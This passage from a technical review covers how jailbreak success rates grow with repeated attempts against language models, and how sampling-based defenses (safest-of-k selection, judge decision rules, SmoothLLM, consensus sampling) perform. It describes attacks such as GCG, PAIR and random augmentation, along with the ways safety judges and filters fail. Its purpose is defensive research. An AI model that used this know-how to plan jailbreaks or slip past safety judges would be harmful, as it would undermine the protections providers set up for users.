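The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker would need to reach a given success rate. Using data from 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted that random augmentation would need 466 attempts to succeed on 95% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, with success scored by one judge. The measured number was 484. For another attack on the same model, they predicted 382 and measured 320.

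A tester with a limited number of attempts can estimate the exponent α more precisely by adding requests than by making very many attempts on each. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate was most precise with about 1,000 requests and ten attempts on each. This is because hard requests determine α, and a small set of requests contains too few of them.

The Beta distribution is an approximation. It passed Feng and colleagues' statistical test in nine of the 12 cases. In the other three, they saw signs of more requests with success chances near 0 or 1 than the distribution predicts. The forecasts were too low in nine of the 12 cases and too high in two, which suggests that success at large N grows somewhat faster than the formula predicts. Feng and colleagues noticed this bias but left its cause for later work.

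### Why the stronger attack can change with N

If two attacks differ in α, the one that does better on a single attempt can do worse over many. Feng and colleagues compared random augmentation with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that, when added to a request, makes other models more likely to comply. Against GPT-4.1 mini, ADV-LLM had the higher success rate on a single attempt, but random augmentation overtook it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, random augmentation succeeded on 93% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75%.

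The fitted distributions show why:

| | ADV-LLM | Random augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| β | 0.44 | 2.14 |
| Average success per attempt | 27% | 15% |
| Requests with a p below 0.1% | 26% | 11% |

ADV-LLM often succeeds on the first attempt, but on many requests it almost never works, and more attempts help little. Random augmentation succeeds less often on easy requests, but there are fewer requests on which it almost never works.

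A developer who tested each attack once would therefore prepare for the wrong one if the real attacker could try more than a few times. The ranking of two models or two defenses can reverse in the same way, because an average success rate doesn't show how many requests have a chance of success close to zero.

### Whether the curve becomes exponential

The power law depends on some requests being almost impossible to jailbreak. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong enough attack can remove this condition. They used automated methods to find text likely to make a model comply, added it to harmful requests, and drew repeated responses from open models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. Success grew slowly without the added text, roughly as a power law, but the failure share on many models fell much faster when the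 text was included.

Halder and colleagues describe both patterns with one formula. At large N,

failure share ≈ C N^(-ν) e^(-μN)

where C, ν and μ are constants. The first factor in N is a power law with exponent ν, and the second is exponential. Which one matters depends on the hardest requests. If some requests have success chances arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the hardest request has a minimum success chance, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually takes over.

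In Halder and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.2 3B, most requests had almost no chance of getting a harmful response without added text. With the added text, even the safest requests had about a 10% chance per attempt. The exponential factor is then 0.9^N, which falls to 0.5% after 50 attempts and 0.003% after 100. For a GPT model they also tested, the curve stayed close to a power law under the same kind of attack. They conclude that the crossover depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model.

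Halder and colleagues also built a theoretical model of this process from the physics of spin glasses, which are magnetic materials with disordered interactions. In it, possible responses form clusters, one of which is unsafe, and adversarial text acts like a magnetic field that pulls the model toward that cluster. A weak field raises the exponent of the power law, and a strong one makes the decay exponential. In fits to real language models, ν and μ both tend to rise as the added text gets longer, which agrees qualitatively with the theory. They could not follow their curves below a failure share of about 0.1%.

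Biroli disagrees with both the power law and this account of the crossover. He argues that the exponent was never constant and that the exponential stretch may come from the size of the test set. In a set of 400 requests, for example, once all but the hardest have almost certainly succeeded, the failure share is the hardest request's chance of failure divided by 400. That chance falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as it does for any single request. A larger set would probably include a harder request, so the exponential stretch would start later.

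Biroli attacked Qwen 2.5 3B with 400 requests, making 10,000 attempts on each. According to his main judge, even the hardest request succeeded at least 90 times. The curve followed his formula until the hardest request dominated, then became exponential. When he repeated the analysis on random subsets of the requests, the curves for smaller subsets departed from the formula earlier, as his explanation implies.

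The main judge in this example also raised many false alarms. A person checked 97 responses to the 20 hardest requests, all flagged by the main judge but not by a stricter one, and found only two harmful. Most of the apparent successes on the requests that determine the crossover were therefore not real. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, every request appears to have at least a 1% chance of success, however well the model refuses. This minimum chance is the condition that makes Halder and colleagues' formula exponential. Under the stricter judge, five requests never succeeded, and Biroli estimated that the crossover would come only at around 20,000 attempts.

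None of this refutes Halder and colleagues' result for adversarial text. Biroli's explanation fits their observation that added text makes the crossover come earlier, since making the hardest request easier also makes it dominate the average sooner. But he tested random noise, and his theory excludes attacks that optimize their text. The two studies also count different things, because Halder and colleagues drew many responses to each prompt, while Biroli's long runs used a new version of the request for every response.

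### Biroli's barrier model

Biroli starts from the chance q that one particular version of a request gets a harmful response. He imagines that the model has to cross two barriers to produce one. The first, A, depends only on the request. The second, B, also depends on the random changes in that version. At temperature T,

q = e^(-A - B/T)

with an upper limit of 1. B follows an exponential distribution, so small values are common and very large ones are rare. Some requests have generally higher second barriers than others. Five numbers then describe a model under a given type of random change: the average and spread of A, the average and spread of a number that sets the typical size of B, and the correlation between the two.

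Averaging q over all versions gives p for the request. In Biroli's model, p is approximately log-normal across requests, meaning that its logarithm approximately follows a normal distribution. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the fitted distribution has a median p of about 1.2%. The median was nearly 50% before Qwen was trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution. The next table compares the Beta example from above with Biroli's fit for Qwen 2.5 7B. They describe different data, so only the rate at which the shares shrink matters here:

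| Requests with a p below | Beta (α = 0.4, β = 4) | Log-normal (Qwen 2.5 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 12% | 7.7% |
| 0.01% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.001% | 1.9% | 0.003% |

In the Beta column, each value is about 40% of the one above it. In the log-normal column, that percentage falls from row to row, so the exponent of the success curve keeps rising as N grows, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of N.

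Biroli measured this rise directly on Qwen 2.5 7B, in a range where no single request dominated the average. With the stricter judge, the exponent rose from 0.13 at 30 attempts to 0.37 at 300 and 0.65 at 3,000. Making ten times as many attempts would remove about 26% of the remaining failures at an exponent of 0.13, and about 78% at 0.65.

He then compared forecasts based on versions 1 to 100 of each request with separate runs of up to 10,000 attempts. With his main judge, the log-normal forecast of the failure share was off by a factor of about 1.2 on both Qwen models, while the Beta forecast was off by factors of 1.6 and 1.9. The log-normal forecast also did better with the stricter judge, and when he counted only responses that both judges flagged. A rising exponent could also explain why SABER's forecasts tended to be too low.

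The choice of distribution matters less for shorter forecasts. A forecast that puts the failure share at 2% when it is really 1% is off by a factor of two, but by only one percentage point. Feng and colleagues' formula was accurate enough to be useful for extrapolating the overall success rate tenfold. The choice matters more for predicting how many attempts the hardest requests will take to succeed.

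#### Versions and responses

In Biroli's model, the attacker can vary the number of versions of a prompt and the number of responses to each version, r. When r is small, success depends mostly on the total number of responses. As r grows, later responses to the same version add less, so new versions become the better use of attempts. This can change if a server charges less for extra responses to a prompt it has already processed.

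Later responses to the same version of a request add less because some versions have a q close to zero. Averaging over versions therefore makes the chance of failing r times fall as a power of r rather than exponentially, just as averaging over requests produces the slow curve across requests. For a typical request to Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, the exponent was about 0.14, so ten times as many responses to one version would remove only about 27% of the failures once r is large. For Gemma 2 9B it was about 2.5, so repeating one version works almost as well as making new ones.

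The second barrier also seems to correspond to something inside the model. Biroli recorded the internal state of Qwen 2.5 3B after it had read each version of a request but before it began to respond. A linear formula applied to that state explained about 69% of the variation in the logarithm of q among versions of the same request. These versions differed only in the random noise he had added to the request's numerical form, so that noise largely determines a version's chance of success. Sampling then determines whether a particular response succeeds.

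#### The effect of temperature

In Biroli's model, only the second barrier depends on temperature. Temperature therefore makes less difference than in the two-token example at the start, where the formula divided the whole gap between the scores by the temperature.

For a typical request to Qwen 2.5 3B, the fixed barrier A is about 1.8. If a version of the request has a q of 1% at temperature 1, its q would be about 0.06% at temperature 0.5 and 2.5% at 1.5. Without the fixed barrier, the figures would be 0.01% and 4.6%. Biroli tested the formula on 100 requests at four temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5, using parameters he had fitted at temperature 1. Including the fixed barrier reduced the error by a factor of 3.7 to 7.5.

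The formula cannot hold down to a temperature of 0. It would make q zero there for almost every version, but Hughes and colleagues found that random augmentation still worked under greedy decoding. Biroli's results are therefore weak evidence about models that run close to greedy decoding.

### What data would separate the accounts

The Beta and log-normal accounts differ most clearly in how the exponent behaves at large N. Under the Beta distribution, the exponent may rise at first but levels off at α once N is well above β, while under the log-normal it keeps rising. If some requests can never succeed, the exponent eventually falls toward zero instead.

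Hughes and colleagues' published success rates on commercial models are not enough to determine whether the per-attempt success probability p follows a log-normal or a Beta distribution across requests. On five of the six text models, the failure share shrank by a larger fraction from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts than from 100 to 1,000. The exception was Claude 3 Opus, where overturned flags had probably flattened the end of the curve. This pattern fits a log-normal, but it also fits a Beta distribution with a large β whose curve has not leveled off yet. Because each run stopped at its first success, the data contain at most one success per request, which is a weak basis for estimating very small values of p.

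A decisive test would need many more requests. If 1% of a set of 400 remain without a success, the estimate of that share is based on four requests. Measuring it to within about a tenth of its value would take roughly 100 such requests, which means a set of about 10,000. The judge's false alarm rate would also have to be well below the smallest p under study, or people would have to check the flagged responses.

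A larger set would also help settle the dispute over exponential growth. Researchers could apply the same adversarial text to sets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 requests of the same kind. The crossover should move to larger N as the set grows if it comes from the hardest request in a finite set, but stay in about the same place if the text gives every request a minimum chance of success. For the result to apply to both studies, they would need to test both many responses to one prompt and a new version of the prompt for each response.

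Biroli tested five open models with 3 billion to 9 billion parameters, but ran the 10,000-attempt test on only two, both from the Qwen family. Feng and colleagues included one commercial model, GPT-4.1 mini, but measured success only up to 1,000 attempts. A developer who wants to use either formula on a current frontier model would first have to check it on that model, with the same kind of attack and a judge strict enough for the number of attempts.

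## Drawing several responses and keeping the safest

If a jailbreak works on only some draws, a provider can draw several responses and return a harmless one. This defense, safest-of-k selection, has four steps:

1. The model generates k responses to the user's prompt, which stays unchanged.
2. A judge scores each response for safety.
3. A decision rule compares the scores.
4. The system returns one of the responses or refuses.

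The user never sees the discarded responses. The defense needs no retraining, but it can take up to k times as much computing, and the system can't show any text until the judge has scored it.

### What a perfect judge could do

Suppose the judge always ranks harmless responses above harmful ones, and the system must return one of the k responses. It then returns a harmful response only if all k are harmful, which happens with probability p^k.

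With p = 0.3, which is about how often Hughes and colleagues' successful prompts worked a second time, five draws reduce the risk from 30% to 0.24%. With p = 0.95, five draws only reduce it to 77%, and getting below 1% would take 90 draws. Selection is therefore effective against jailbreaks that depend on a lucky draw, but weak against those that work nearly every time.

As the number of draws grows, prompts with a p close to 1 soon account for most of the average failure rate across a set of requests. If every prompt has a p of 0.5, a harmful response gets through 3.1% of the time with five draws and 0.1% with ten. If the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of p^k is 1/(k + 1), which is 17% with five draws and 9% with ten. This variation in p slows the defender's progress in the same way that it slows an attacker's on a mixed set of requests.

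If the system can refuse, a perfect judge could block every harmful response even if the system drew only one, and further draws would only help it find a harmless response to return. The safety benefit of drawing several responses therefore depends on how the system handles the mistakes of an imperfect judge.

### Three decision rules for an imperfect judge

Let m be the judge's miss rate, the share of harmful responses it passes, and f its false alarm rate (written e earlier). A draw can pass in two ways. It can be harmful and missed, with probability pm, or harmless and correctly passed, with probability (1 - p)(1 - f). The total chance that a draw passes is

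s = pm + (1 - p)(1 - f)

and the share of passing draws that are harmful is pm/s.

A lenient rule returns any draw that passes and refuses only if none does. At least one of k draws passes with probability 1 - (1 - s)^k, so harm gets through with probability

(pm/s) × (1 - (1 - s)^k)

A strict rule refuses if the judge flags any of the draws. All k must pass, which has probability s^k, and the one the system returns must be harmful, which has probability pm/s. The product is

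pm × s^(k-1)

Under a majority rule, the defense refuses if the judge flags most of the draws, and otherwise returns one that passed. The chance of harm is pm/s times the chance that more than half of the draws pass.

The next table applies these rules to an attack with p = 0.9 and a judge with a 5% error rate in both directions (m = f = 0.05). The figures are calculated from the formulas rather than measured on a real system, and they assume the judge's errors on different draws are independent. The last column assumes the system draws one response at a time and stops as soon as the outcome is settled.

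| Rule | Harmful response returned to an attacker | Harmless requests refused | Average draws per harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw, checked | 4.5% | 5% | 1 |
| Lenient, k = 5 | 17.0% | less than 0.001% | 1.05 |
| Majority, k = 5 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 3.2 |
| Strict, k = 5 | 0.002% | 22.6% | 4.5 |

With the same judge and k, the chance of harm differs by a factor of about 10,000 between the lenient and strict rules. The lenient rule is less safe than checking a single draw, because it gives the judge five chances to miss something. Under that rule, each additional draw increases the risk, up to a limit of pm/s, which is 32% here. To lower that limit to 1%, the judge's miss rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

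The strict rule treats each flag as evidence about the prompt, because a prompt that produces one harmful response will probably produce others. The system therefore refuses even if the response it would have returned looks fine. But this rule refuses more than a fifth of harmless requests and needs all five draws for the rest. The lenient rule usually stops after one draw on a harmless request, so it adds little computation on ordinary traffic.

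In this example, the majority rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single checked draw. But this advantage depends on the attack producing mostly harmful responses. At p = 0.3, most draws are harmless and pass, so the majority rule lets a harmful response through 1.8% of the time, compared with 1.5% for one checked draw, 2.2% for the lenient rule and 0.3% for the strict rule.

A system that must always return one of its draws does much worse. At p = 0.9, with the same judge and five draws, it would return a harmful response 64% of the time. A perfect judge would only reduce that to 59%, so being able to refuse helps far more here than ranking the responses better.

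#### Judges that give graded scores

Many judges score responses on a scale instead of passing or flagging them, and the system can return the response with the best score. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analyzed this method for choosing correct answers, along with a formula that matches the lenient rule. As the number of draws grows, the quality of the chosen answer comes to depend only on the answers at the very top of the scale.

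The judge's average accuracy can therefore be a misleading guide to safety. Suppose an attack has a p of 0.9 and the judge gives its top score to 20% of harmless responses and 0.1% of harmful ones. With enough draws, the system will almost always return a response with a top score, and about 4% of those will be harmful. If the judge gives its top score to 1% of harmful responses instead, the figure rises to 31%.

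### When the judge makes the same mistake on every draw

Responses to one prompt tend to resemble each other, so a judge that misses the harm in one may miss it in all of them. In the extreme case, the judge passes every harmful response for 5% of attacks and catches every one for the other 95%, so its average miss rate is still 5%. If we ignore false alarms, a prompt with a p of 0.9 then gets a harmful response through 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% of the time under all three rules, whatever k is. Similarly, if the judge flags every response to 5% of harmless requests, the system refuses that 5% under any of the rules. In both cases, the extra draws add computation without changing these rates.

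Real judges fall between this case and full independence, but even a small amount of shared error removes most of the strict rule's advantage. If the judge can't detect harmful responses to one attack in 100, the strict rule lets harm through about 0.9% of the time at p = 0.9. That is about 500 times the 0.002% in the table, and more draws would hardly reduce it. An attacker can also search for prompts that fool the judge.

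Using several judges may not solve this. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking a majority vote made the accepted answers less reliable on these problems, though not on a set of science questions. Voting can backfire because a wrong answer that fools most judges is more likely to pass a vote than a single check. The strict rule's value depends on how strongly judges' errors about harmful content are correlated across draws from the same jailbreak, which nobody seems to have measured.

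### Why more draws can make an accepted response less trustworthy

The best evidence on the lenient rule comes from programming. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), models wrote solutions to short coding problems, and a basic set of tests served as the judge. The researchers then checked the passing solutions against a much more thorough set. A solution that passed only the basic tests was a false success, like a harmful response that a safety judge misses.

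More attempts raised the chance that some solution would pass the basic tests, but did not make the tests better at detecting wrong solutions. Accuracy therefore had a ceiling even with unlimited attempts. Weaker models more often produced wrong solutions that passed, and some could not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt no matter how many attempts they made.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts a system should make if mistakes carry a penalty. They counted a correct solution as a gain of 1, a false success as a loss, and no solution as 0. When the loss from a false success was four times the gain from a correct solution, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even with free computing. When the loss was large enough, it was best to make no attempts.

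This happens because later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a solution that passes is more likely to be wrong. False successes rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers found no clear reason for the difference.

The same thing would happen with a safety judge. Suppose that 90% of requests are harmless and never produce a harmful response, while 10% are attacks with a p of 0.9. The judge again makes 5% errors of both kinds, independently on each draw. Under the lenient rule, the first response to pass becomes less trustworthy the longer it takes to appear:

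| First draw to pass | Chance that it is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0.5% |
| 2nd | 7% |
| 3rd | 27% |
| 5th | 32% |

A harmless request rarely gets two flags in a row, so a prompt that does is almost certainly an attack. In this example, allowing a second draw gives a useful answer to another 4.3% of all requests and a harmful one to another 0.4%. A third draw adds useful answers for 0.2% of requests and harmful ones for 0.3%. If a harmful answer does as much harm as a useful answer does good, the system should stop after two draws. If it does more than 11 times as much, one draw is best, and above 190 times, the system should refuse everything. For a model that could help someone build a weapon, a provider might well judge the harm to be more than 190 times the good.

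Stroebl and colleagues' basic coding tests never rejected a correct solution, whereas safety judges flag some harmless responses. Those false alarms are the main reason for drawing a second response to a harmless request.

### Choosing the most helpful response that passes

A provider usually wants the most helpful safe response rather than the safest one, which may be a refusal. A common design therefore uses two models. A safety filter removes the responses it classifies as harmful, and a reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, ranks the rest.

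Ranking can make the filter's mistakes worse, because a detailed answer to a dangerous question may look more helpful than a polite refusal. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) uses the term "safety hacking" for when the system picks a harmful response that passed the filter. If each draw has a 1% chance of being harmful, passing the filter and outranking every harmless response, the system will return such a response at least 63% of the time with 100 draws and 99% with 500. The same formula gives an attacker's chance of success over repeated attempts, but here the defender's own system makes the draws.

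Wachi and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation in which 39% of draws were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly removed the other 60%. The reward model's errors were much larger on unsafe draws, so it occasionally gave one a very high score. With a single draw, 2.3% of the responses that passed were unsafe. With 8,192 draws, the system chose an unsafe response 99.96% of the time. When it instead chose at random among the responses that passed, the rate stayed near 2.3%.

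The effect was much smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues collected 714 harmful requests from three public sets and drew 256 responses to each from Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama Guard 3 8B, an open safety classifier, acted as the filter, and a separate classifier decided which responses were really harmful. They compared two reward models on the same responses:

| | Beaver | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
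| Harmful response returned, k = 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Harmful response returned, k = 256 | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| of which no harmless response had passed | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| of which a harmful response outranked the harmless ones | 11.7% | 5.3% |

Drawing more responses made the system less safe when Beaver ranked them and safer when Skywork did. The filter and the responses were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the ranking, and a provider that tested only the filter would have missed it.

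These rates count only the requests that got an answer. With a larger k, at least one response is more likely to pass, so the system refuses fewer harmful requests. The share of all requests that got a harmful answer may therefore have risen more than the Beaver column shows, and fallen less than the Skywork column shows, if it fell at all.

Wachi and colleagues also tested a more cautious method, which favors high-reward responses but limits how far the choice can move from a random pick among the responses that passed the filter. They proved that this limits how much harm ranking can add, whatever k is. The method can't remove harmful responses that the filter let through, and with Skywork it did slightly worse than taking the response with the highest reward (8.7% against 6.8%).

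Another approach is to combine helpfulness and safety in a single score. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a search for the smallest harm penalty that keeps the average harm score below a set limit. A larger penalty would reduce helpfulness unnecessarily. But the harm score also comes from a trained model, so the limit is only as reliable as that model.

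### Published tests against jailbreaks

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SAFFRON-1*, tested how much safety a defender can buy with extra computing. They used a strong attack that forces the model's response to begin with compliant text. The target was Llama 3 8B, and Llama Guard 3 1B scored the candidate responses. Best-of-N sampling, the usual name for drawing several responses and returning the one with the highest score, competed with methods that score a response while the model is still writing it. All the defenses had the same computing budget:

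| Defense | Attack success, Ai2 Refusals | Attack success, Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N sampling | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search explore many partial responses and continue the most promising ones. Both do well on reasoning problems, but they call the safety model so often that little compute remains for generating alternatives. Best-of-N sampling calls it only once per response. Qiu and colleagues designed SAFFRON-1 to search with less compute, using a safety model trained to score every possible next token in one call. SAFFRON-1 needed about 60 trillion arithmetic operations per prompt to reduce attack success to around 40%, while the best of the other methods needed about 190 trillion.

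Extra computing helped, but more slowly than p^k would suggest. With SAFFRON-1, the attack success rate on Harmful HEx-PHI fell from 82.7% when the search followed one candidate response at a time to 55.8% with eight and 33.6% with 64. If all requests had been equally risky, the candidates independent and the scores perfect, 25 candidates would have brought the rate below 1%. But the candidates in a search are far from independent because they share much of their text. Some requests probably also produced harmful text nearly every time, and the small safety model must have missed some of it.

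Two features of the test make its results hard to apply to a real product. Responses were limited to 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words, which is too short to show whether an answer would have stayed safe. Best-of-N sampling also always returned its highest-scoring response, however low the score. Refusing when even the best response scored below some threshold might have blocked many of the attacks that still succeeded, but the test did not try this.

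Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, tested a defense closer to the majority rule. The system generates three to five responses with different random seeds or sampling settings, classifies each as safe or harmful, and returns one with the majority label. If there is a tie, it refuses or returns the most conservative response, and if every response looks harmful, it sends a standard refusal. This takes three to five times as much generation, plus the computation needed to classify the responses.

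The researchers tested this majority defense and four others on six open models with 1 billion to 4 billion parameters, using 74 jailbreak prompts for each combination of model and defense. The majority defense did better than filtering prompts for suspicious words and patterns, but worse than generating one response and having a separate model, DeepSeek-R1, check it. About 13% to 15% of the prompts still worked against the majority defense on Qwen 3 1.7B and DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, while none worked against the single check on DeepSeek-R1 1.5B or Qwen 3 4B. This fits the calculations above, in which a better judge can help more than extra draws, but the study did not vary the two separately.

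It also can't show how much the majority defense helped, because Jaiswal and colleagues tested the undefended models on a different and generally simpler set of prompts. Only one of those 73 jailbreak prompts succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 1.5B without any defense, a much lower rate than with the majority defense on the harder set. Because the prompts differed, the higher rate doesn't mean that voting made the model less safe. Running the same prompts with and without the defense would show its effect.

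Two other studies tested selection as part of a larger system. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), over 90% of responses were safe with ten draws per prompt, compared with 60% for an earlier safety-training method. The model had also gone through new safety training, so selection accounts for only part of the gain. According to the paper, drawing more responses does not always help when the scoring models make errors. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) compared several ways of steering a model while it generates. One of them produced safe responses largely by keeping them very short, which made them much less useful, so its safety rate alone is misleading.

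These tests all used small open models. They show that selection can reduce the harm from some attacks, but they don't reliably estimate its effect on current frontier models, which have much stronger refusals and safety checks.

### Using agreement between models instead of a judge

Some harmful outputs are almost impossible for a judge to recognize, such as a program with a well-hidden security flaw or an ordinary-looking image that carries a secret message. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes using several models and accepting a response only if enough of them could plausibly have written it. This method doesn't require inspecting the content.

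In each round, the system picks one of the models at random, draws a response, and asks every model how likely it would have been to produce that exact response. It then accepts the response with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all the probabilities)

where s here is the number of models the provider assumes to be safe. If the system has not accepted anything after k rounds, it refuses.

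Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If all three give a response the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the system always accepts it. If one gives it 8% and the other two give it 0.01% each, the ratio is about 0.004, so the system almost always rejects it. A single compromised model therefore has little chance of getting its own unusual outputs accepted.

Kalai and colleagues proved that after k rounds, the risk of an unsafe output is at most k times the average risk of the s safest models. If two safe models each have a risk of 0.01%, ten rounds have a risk of at most 0.1%, however dangerous the third model is. As with the lenient rule, more rounds mean fewer refusals but a higher limit on the risk. If each round has a 30% chance of producing an accepted response, the system refuses about 3% of the time after ten rounds. That chance depends on how much the models' outputs overlap.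 For long texts, even harmless models may overlap so little that the system would refuse nearly everything. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by identifying models that seem unsafe for a particular task and excluding them from the decision.

The guarantee is most useful against a hidden flaw in one model. Kalai and colleagues expect it to help less against jailbreaks, because the same jailbreak often works on many models. If a prompt gives even the safest models a 30% risk of a harmful response, the limit for ten rounds is ten times that, or 300%, which guarantees nothing.

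## Altering the prompt at random and voting over the answers

A perturb-and-vote defense makes k randomly altered copies of the prompt, gets a response to each, and follows the majority. If an attack depends on the exact characters of the prompt, it should fail on most of the copies. Safest-of-k selection, by contrast, draws all of its responses from the attacker's original prompt.

The idea comes from image recognition, where an attacker can change a photo's pixels too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. Randomized smoothing counters this by adding random noise to many copies of the photo, classifying each copy and returning the most common label. The attacker tuned the changes to one exact image, so the noise usually stops them from working. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*,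 credit the basic idea to a 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues. For images, the method also comes with a mathematical guarantee that if one label wins the vote by a wide enough margin, no change to the pixels below a certain size can alter the result.

Language models write text instead of choosing a label, and two responses are almost never identical, so a defender can't pick the most common response. A judge first has to sort the responses into two groups.

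### How SmoothLLM works

*SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes a defense designed mainly against GCG, an automated attack that searches for text to add to the end of a harmful request. The added text usually looks like gibberish, but it makes the model comply. GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna 13B and 51% of requests to Llama 2 7B, two open models from 2023. Some kinds of random change to 10% of the added characters cut both rates to below 1%.

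SmoothLLM has five steps:

1. It makes k copies of the prompt and randomly alters a set percentage of the characters in each. It can insert extra characters, replace scattered characters or replace one continuous stretch.
2. The model responds to every copy.
3. A judge labels each response as a jailbreak or not.
4. The system compares the share of jailbreaks with a threshold, normally one half.
5. If the share is above the threshold, the system returns a random response from those labeled as jailbreaks. Otherwise it returns a random response from the rest.

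The changes cover the whole prompt, because the defender doesn't know which part the attacker added, if any. With an even number of copies, a tie counts as safe.

When most of the copies produce a harmful response, SmoothLLM returns a harmful response, whereas the majority rule in the previous section would refuse. The difference is probably due to the judge, which in the GCG tests only checked whether a response contained a typical refusal phrase. By that standard, a normal answer to a harmless question also counts as a jailbreak, so a system that refused whenever most responses counted as jailbreaks would refuse almost everything. SmoothLLM instead uses the vote to choose between answering and refusing, and does whatever the model did on most of the copies. A provider whose judge can distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones could refuse when most of the responses are harmful.

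### Results on the models of 2023

With scattered replacements and more than six copies, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both open models. Even two copies, with 10% of the characters replaced, cut the rate from 98.0% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52.0% to 3.1% on Llama 2, because both copies had to produce a jailbreak for the attack to succeed.

Robey and colleagues also tested PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language until the target complies. The next table shows success rates with ten copies and 5% of the characters altered, on a different set of requests:

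| Model | GCG, no defense | GCG, SmoothLLM | PAIR, no defense | PAIR, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 58% | 1% | 82% | 47% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 1% | 76% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 1% | 0% | 50% | 25% |

A much simpler defense, which blocks prompts made of improbable text, stopped GCG as well as SmoothLLM did. It did worse against PAIR, whose prompts read like normal English. PAIR's average success rate was 36% with this filter and 21% with SmoothLLM.

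Raising the threshold barely changed the result for PAIR. Robey and colleagues tried a variant in which all ten copies had to produce a jailbreak, and PAIR still succeeded on 43% of requests to Vicuna. If the code applied that threshold, most of the successful prompts must have worked on every copy, and adding copies would not have stopped them. But the paper's description of this variant can't be entirely right. As described, the system answers the original prompt whenever at least one copy fails to produce a jailbreak. That would let most GCG attacks through, but the reported success rates for GCG are close to zero.

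An attacker who knows about the defense can design an attack to get past it. Robey and colleagues tried this by running GCG against a mathematical approximation of SmoothLLM, and the resulting prompts worked no better than ordinary GCG prompts. This is weak evidence about other attacks, since the prompts still relied on fragile added text.

Typos also make ordinary questions harder to answer. PIQA tests everyday physical knowledge with two answer options per question, so guessing scores 50%. Llama 2 scored 76.7% without the defense. With 5% of the characters altered in one continuous stretch, it scored 70.3% with 20 copies and 58.0% with two. On OpenBookQA, a science test with four options, the same alteration with 20 copies lowered the score from 33.8% to 25.6%, about the same as guessing. Robey and colleagues describe the results on this test as particularly close to those without the defense.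 Altering 2% of the characters lowered the scores less, to 72.6% on PIQA and 31.6% on OpenBookQA.

### What the guarantee assumes

Robey and colleagues derived a formula for the chance that SmoothLLM stops an attack. It assumes that the added text stops working exactly when at least c of its characters change. Let α be the chance that a random alteration changes that many. The defense succeeds if at least half of the k copies resist, which has probability

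Σ C(k, t) α^t (1 - α)^(k-t)

where t runs from k/2, rounded up, to k, and C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of k.

In the tests on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, of which the last 96 were adversarial. Suppose that changing five of those 96 is enough to break the attack. Altering 5% of the prompt replaces eight characters, and at least five of the replacements change the adversarial part about 51% of the time. Ten copies then give the defender only a 66% chance of success. Altering 10% of the prompt replaces 16 characters, which raises α to about 99%, and the defense almost never fails. (The paper's printed formula for α miscounts the ways in which the altered positions can fall within the adversarial text. These figures use the standard count.)

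The formula is correct only for attacks that fit the assumption. In image recognition, the guarantee covers every change below a certain size, whatever the attacker's method. Here, the guarantee doesn't cover an attack that still works after a few typos. That excludes most attacks that use a persuasive story, as well as the prompts of Best-of-N jailbreaking, which the attacker has filled with typos while keeping them readable. The assumption also leaves out the randomness of sampling.

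### Changing the wording instead of the characters

Ji and colleagues designed SemanticSmooth because SmoothLLM often fails against attacks in ordinary language and its typos make harmless requests hard to follow. SemanticSmooth rewrites the prompt while trying to keep its meaning. It can correct the spelling, put the verbs in the past tense, swap in synonyms, translate, summarize, paraphrase or change the format. The model itself does the rewriting, and each copy differs because the model samples its text. The vote works as in SmoothLLM, so the system returns a harmful response if harmful responses win.

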